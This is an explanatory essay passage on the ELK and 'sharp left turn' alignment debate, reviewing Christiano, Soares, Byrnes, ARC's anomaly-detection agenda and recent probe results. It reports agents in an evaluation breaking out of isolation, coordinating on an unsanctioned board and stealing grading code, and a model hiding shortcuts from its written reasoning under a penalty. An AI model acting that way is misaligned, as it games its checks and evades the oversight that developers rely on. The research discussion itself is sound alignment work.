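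Christiano illustrated this with an imaginary cryptographer who wants to stop attackers from secretly intercepting and altering messages between two people. The cryptographer proposes a better way to distribute encryption keys. A skeptic replies that the real difficulty is that security is hard, and that working on known attacks ignores the unknown ones. Christiano admitted this was an unfair summary of Wentworth's view, but he thought people with a good security mindset spend most of their time on concrete risks. He added that if the risks share a deeper cause, people should be able to show how it causes a problem in a particular case.

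Kinyanjui, another commenter, added the example of an engineer at the US National Security Agency who is building a quantum computer. A cryptographer can defend against every attack in the accepted model and still lose to someone whose machine breaks the model's assumptions. This is a fair point against relying only on known attacks. But a quantum computer is also a concrete threat that a cryptographer can study and prepare for, and Soares's critics were asking him for a similarly concrete threat.

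Another commenter suggested that Christiano wanted concrete problems while Soares and his MIRI colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted concrete solutions. Christiano disagreed, saying that Soares and Yudkowsky were "vague about everything". ARC was writing algorithms meant to solve ELK and looking for cases where they would fail. Christiano expected the two to say that ARC was concrete only about the parts that didn't matter. The commenter agreed with him that the real dispute was about what kind of concreteness was possible or desirable.

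Wentworth still thought his method used strictly more evidence than Christiano's, because it also drew on patterns that nobody could yet state precisely. But someone, apparently Wentworth, answered Christiano's defense with "This was a good reply, I basically buy it." Their remaining difference may have been small, since both men wanted to generalize from examples of failure. They disagreed about how much weight to give a suspected pattern before anyone could point to clear examples of it.

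### The replies in September

Greenblatt had tentatively agreed with Soares's statement that Christiano's family of plans offers little hope under certain conditions. In the comments on the September follow-up, he said he couldn't remember exactly what he had said or thought earlier, but would now accept only that "this specific plan is much less likely to work". He thought work on various parts of the plan would be a good bet even if he were quite confident that Soares's conditions held.

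This claim is much weaker than the one Soares proposed, because it concerns one plan rather than a whole family of them and allows that the plan's parts could be useful elsewhere. For example, a reporter that worked only until the sharp left turn could still help developers choose which model to trust before then. But Greenblatt accepted that Soares's conditions would badly damage the plan as a whole. Greenblatt hadn't published a research agenda of his own, so readers could compare his comment only with Soares's account of the plan.

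Soares did not say why Christiano refused to accept the statement, but the July comment suggests a reason. Christiano had already considered several ways an AI could gain abilities without gradient descent and found none that would defeat his plans, so he had little reason to accept that such gains alone would do so.

Another commenter asked how ELK could replace the perfect objective in Greenblatt's plan. Developers might give the AI a rough objective, such as "do what I intend", and check its internal knowledge for signs of deliberate deception. The commenter argued that this would produce, at best, an AI that didn't knowingly deceive them. It could still deceive them unknowingly, and probably would if training favored AIs that were unaware of their own deception.

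A reply from ARC's side described a different use for ELK. Developers would use the reporter's answers to choose actions that kept people safe and gave them time and space to develop according to their present preferences. The actions should also lead to outcomes that people in the future would approve of, mainly by keeping as many options open as possible until those people had worked out what they wanted. The reporter would only have to answer factual questions, such as whether people were still alive and free to make up their own minds, so nobody would have to fully describe a good future in advance.

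The commenter from ARC saw two or three big difficulties with this idea, expected others, and didn't think the sketch should persuade anyone. But they thought the idea was unlikely to be the weakest part of the plan. If the plan failed, they expected it to fail at an earlier step.

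## Is a sharp left turn likely, and would a reporter keep up with it?

Christiano and Greenblatt argued about whether ELK could keep working through a sharp left turn. Other researchers who commented on Soares's July post doubted that one would happen. If they are right, ELK won't need to.

### Doubts about the turn

Soares wrote a dialogue with what he called a fairly straw version of the alignment researchers Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah. Their imaginary plan was to train the AI while watching for goals that diverge from the training objective, and then hope for the best.

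Shah himself agreed that his plans mostly don't address the sharp left turn. He took Soares to mean that capabilities have roughly one natural structure, which nearly any AGI would end up with, and that an AI would at some point go from being muddled overall to having clean capabilities but muddled alignment. Shah thought this unlikely and preferred to work on the futures he did expect. If Soares claimed only that the default structure is dangerous and that others are possible, Shah would answer that close oversight of an AI's results and reasoning might steer training toward a safer one.

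Ngo gave Soares's view perhaps 20% credence. He shared Soares's worry but was less confident, and he was unsure how far past human level the turn would come. He also thought someone might find a solution nobody had considered, though he admitted this made his position hard to argue with. Even so, he wanted more people to work on the possibility that the problem is as hard as Soares thinks.

Quintin Pope criticized the evolution analogy. Natural selection shaped how people learn and what they find rewarding, but it never acted directly on anyone's goals. Each person acquires values by learning over a lifetime, and Pope thought this resembles AI training much more closely than evolution does. Human learning also supplies more evidence, since billions of people have grown up with different brains and surroundings, while the human species evolved only once. In his thinking, he gave about 66%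 of the weight to individual human learning, about 4% to evolution, and the other 30% to evidence from fields such as economics and machine learning.

Values look fairly sturdy by that evidence. Pope expected that a person who grew up loving dogs and then gained enormous power would not erase dogs from the world. This is a reason to think an AI's values could survive a jump in its abilities. It gives less reason to expect that training would instill the right values in the first place, since parents often raise children who want things the parents never intended.

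In a 2023 essay, Pope extended the argument to capabilities. Most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies. Human culture let each generation keep some of what the last had learned. Progress then suddenly sped up, because brains learn far faster than genes change. AI developers don't discard billions of steps of learning after every small adjustment, so Pope did not expect AI progress to jump for the same reason. He still thought AI might advance very quickly by doing AI research or gathering its own training data, but he expected alignment methods to carry over fairly well.

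### How much an AI learns on its own

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, agrees that evolution is a poor model of AI training, but he thinks Pope's account of culture leaves out how people select good ideas and build on them. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, without any new data. They can tell whether an idea makes sense, an ability Byrnes calls discernment. An AI that could generate ideas, select the good ones and keep building on them in any field might go far beyond its training. Byrnes uses "sharp left turn" for the transition to this kind of open-ended learning.

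He uses it to explain why the two camps disagree. Optimists point out that it's usually easier to know what you want than to achieve it. Byrnes, for example, doesn't know how to make a super-plague but is firmly against making one. An AI that has learned such preferences could apply them to things nobody can do yet and ask a person when it is unsure. Pessimists picture an AI that keeps discovering new options and new ways of thinking by itself. Failed experiments would correct its false beliefs, but nothing comparable would correct its values.

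Byrnes thinks the optimists' picture fits AI systems that people supervise closely, such as chatbots whose users supply much of the judgment. He expects developers to build systems that don't need this help, and he leans pessimistic about those. He suggests that the change might take a couple of years.

One reader replied that models improve gradually as developers spend more on computation, so methods that work on one model should mostly work on the next. Byrnes answered that he was talking about a different kind of improvement, such as people going from stone tools to nuclear weapons with basically the same brains their ancestors had 100,000 years ago. He argued that nobody could settle the dispute by observing models that had not yet improved in this way.

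### Abilities that don't come from new weights

In January 2025, Byrnes thought public models could accumulate their own ideas only within a context window, the limited amount of text a model can consider at once. He noted that no AI had proved a long-standing mathematical conjecture on its own, but warned that this could change at any moment.

It has changed. In October 2026 OpenAI posted manuscripts by an unreleased model with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*, October 2026). Most of the problems took only a single prompt, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026). So a model can reach new results by reasoning at length, without anyone adjusting its weights while it works. But Byrnes expected AI to need discernment least in mathematics, because software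 can check a proof. No similar check exists for a business strategy or a moral argument.

Longer reasoning is also hard to separate from gradient descent. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that several measures of AI ability began rising faster around the time reasoning models appeared in 2024. These models work through a problem step by step before answering, so they do more computation after training. But developers taught them to do this with reinforcement learning, which changes the weights by gradient descent.

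Exchange between agents is closer to what Soares described. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), by the independent evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. According to an OpenAI statement that Mowshowitz quoted in *AI #195* (November 2026), five agents also built on other agents' work to run commands on OpenAI's research computers and retrieve private grading code.

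Here knowledge accumulated outside the weights, as it does in human culture, and the agents used it in ways their developers hadn't authorized. But METR thought the agents' main motive was to learn how the evaluation was scored. The incident doesn't show that the agents became more intelligent in general, or that their gains would have led to further gains.

Christiano sees the incident as part of a continuous progression. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he writes that nothing conceptually surprising has to change between a model that tries to hack Hugging Face for reward and one that would try to take over the US government. He expects the changes between today's AI and broadly superhuman AI to be, if anything, smaller than those of the past ten years. He still sees a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman.

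### What the pace of progress shows

METR measures AI progress by "time horizon", the length of the tasks an AI can complete half the time, based on how long they take a skilled human. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and has since reached 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

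*METR Time Horizons* (2026) had found the same tenfold yearly rate early in the year. Before 2024, the rate was about threefold a year. The paper predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of compute spending. METR's November figure shows no slowdown so far.

A steady trend is some evidence against a sudden jump so far. But a time horizon measures what an AI can do. It doesn't measure how the AI gained the ability or what it is trying to achieve. An AI could start learning on its own in Byrnes's sense while the curve kept rising at the same rate. Most of METR's tasks also involve software, where answers are often easy to check. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to verify, though METR reports that models are improving on those too.

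The speed does matter for the reporter. If developers took six months to retrain and test it, the AI's time horizon would roughly triple in the meantime.

### Reading what a model knows

Soares's second premise is that the reporter will fail as the model changes. The closest experiments use probes, small classifiers trained to read a model's internal activity. In 2023, Mallen and colleagues made "quirky" language models that gave wrong answers while retaining knowledge of the right ones. Researchers still use these models as a test, including in *MechELK* (2026), but the models give wrong answers only because they were deliberately trained to.

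*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a model whose internal state held information that its answers didn't reflect, although no one had planted a falsehood. The researchers asked a small model (0.6 billion parameters) whether conclusions followed from given premises. It answered "yes" in all 1,200 trials, which was correct in exactly half of them. A probe that read the model's internal state as it answered was correct in 89.8% of the same trials.

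The researchers also tested the probe on 30 logical structures they had left out of its training. It scored at least 0.90 on every one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In larger models, a probe that read the last piece of the input before any processing scored 0.5. The probe on later stages was therefore reading something the model had worked out rather than a clue in the wording.

This is good evidence that a simple probe can recover knowledge missing from a model's answers and carry over to unfamiliar problems. But the model stayed the same, while Soares was worried about one whose concepts change. The same judgment was also readable in a second model, Phi-3.5, with a score of 0.990, but that is little evidence that a probe would work on a system that has invented its own concepts.

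The researchers also knew every correct answer, so a direct translator and a human simulator would have scored equally well. The experiment therefore doesn't show which one the probe resembles.

Other recent work makes the setting more realistic but does not remove this difficulty. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses Chinese models that their developers had censored for their own reasons, but outsiders can still look up the facts. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) trains one probe to detect whether a mathematics problem is solvable and another to predict what the model will say about it. This separates what the model knows from what it says, but the researchers use the true answer as a stand-in for what the model knows, which they could not do with a fact only the model had discovered. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog likewise contrasts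 ELK, which it calls hard to supervise, with alignment problems that have public benchmarks.

### Training against what a model reveals

In the plan Soares attributed to Greenblatt, developers use the reporter to find bad behavior and then train it away. A Google training run shows one way this could backfire. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) reports that Google accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

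Google's result shows that a model can avoid a penalty by disclosing less in its written reasoning. Written reasoning differs from an ELK reporter because the model writes it and can leave things out, so the result doesn't show that a reporter would fail. But if developers trained an AI to get good answers from its reporter, the AI might similarly learn to represent its plans in ways the reporter couldn't read. The danger is smaller if people only use the reporter to reject bad plans, as in ARC's vault example.

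Reading a model's internals is becoming more urgent anyway. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) says that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. But his team has moved away from trying to understand neural networks completely, toward work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar move in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

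### ARC's search for explanations

In late 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) turned from training a reporter to explaining why a model makes the predictions it does. It still wants a complete explanation, and its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes looking for one in the model's weights and inputs.

In the vault, the predictor normally forecasts footage of a diamond because it represents a diamond that stays where it is. When the thief puts up the screen between frames, the predictor forecasts the same footage for a different reason. Mechanistic anomaly detection would flag that forecast because the usual explanation no longer accounts for it. Nobody would have to translate the predictor's representation of the diamond into English, even if it were more complicated than a basic object. That makes the approach a promising response to Soares's worry about unfamiliar concepts.

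ARC hoped to explain models with heuristic arguments, which are looser than proofs. For example, a researcher might estimate a result by assuming that two parts of a calculation are independent, then correct the estimate if someone finds a connection between them.

In November 2025, the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* set the more concrete goal of predicting a network's outputs better than anyone could by running it on random inputs. Random tests can easily miss a catastrophic behavior that happens once in a billion cases, whereas an explanation of the network might reveal it.

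ARC has met this goal for one simple kind of network. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (Hilton, 2026) describes a way to estimate the average output of a wide network with random weights without running it. The method starts with the statistics of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes them. It beats sampling in theory and in practice. But a network with random weights hasn't learned anything. Hilton compares the result to part of the base case of a proof by induction and expects extending it to trained networks to be much harder.

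ARC researcher Michael Winer sets out the rest of the plan in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026). ARC would watch a model during training, record each new structure as it forms in the weights, and use these records to estimate how often the model would cause a catastrophe. Developers would then train the model to lower the estimate. They would need to make the estimate robust to a model that tries to fool it. Otherwise, they could run into the problem Google found.

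Much of this plan is missing. Winer writes that ARC doesn't fully understand even one non-trivial example of how to identify structure and use it in an estimate, and that continued failure would be a "huge red flag". Nobody has stated mechanistic anomaly detection as a precise mathematical conjecture. Many of Winer's colleagues are still optimistic about it, but ARC has mostly put it aside to work on explaining why models perform well.

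Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers obsolete. He thinks good explanations of neural networks very probably exist, but he gives less than even odds that finding them is practical. In a comment on his announcement, he says ARC can't yet fully explain even the simplest networks.

If the approach worked, it could answer part of Soares's worry about concepts, because developers wouldn't need words for what the AI was thinking. Christiano gives the example of a chess AI that sometimes decides not to play well. ARC's method would never report that the AI "is not trying", but it would estimate a lower chance of winning in those games. Developers could similarly ask how likely an investigation would be to find something horribly wrong, and the estimate should jump when an AI starts trying to take over.

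This doesn't help if the AI could hide its takeover from any investigation. Developers would then have to ask about the world itself, for example whether the diamond is still there. Christiano would like to define the diamond as whatever causes certain patterns in people's observations, but he says this is "far from a complete story". So ARC's new approach has not yet solved the original ELK problem, even in theory.

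ARC's plan also depends on observing training, which matters for Soares's other premise. Winer explains that ARC wants to watch structures form in the network because they may be impossible to find afterwards. Most cryptographers believe someone could scramble a program so thoroughly that reading its code would reveal nothing beyond what it does, and a trained neural network might be just as opaque. But if an AI gains an ability by writing notes or exchanging messages with other agents, no new structure forms in its weights for ARC to record. ARC would have to predict from the existing weights what the AI could do with notes that nobody had seen during training.

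Readers asked Christiano whether the agenda would extend to AI systems that keep learning after deployment, or to many agents interacting over long periods. He did not reply to either question.
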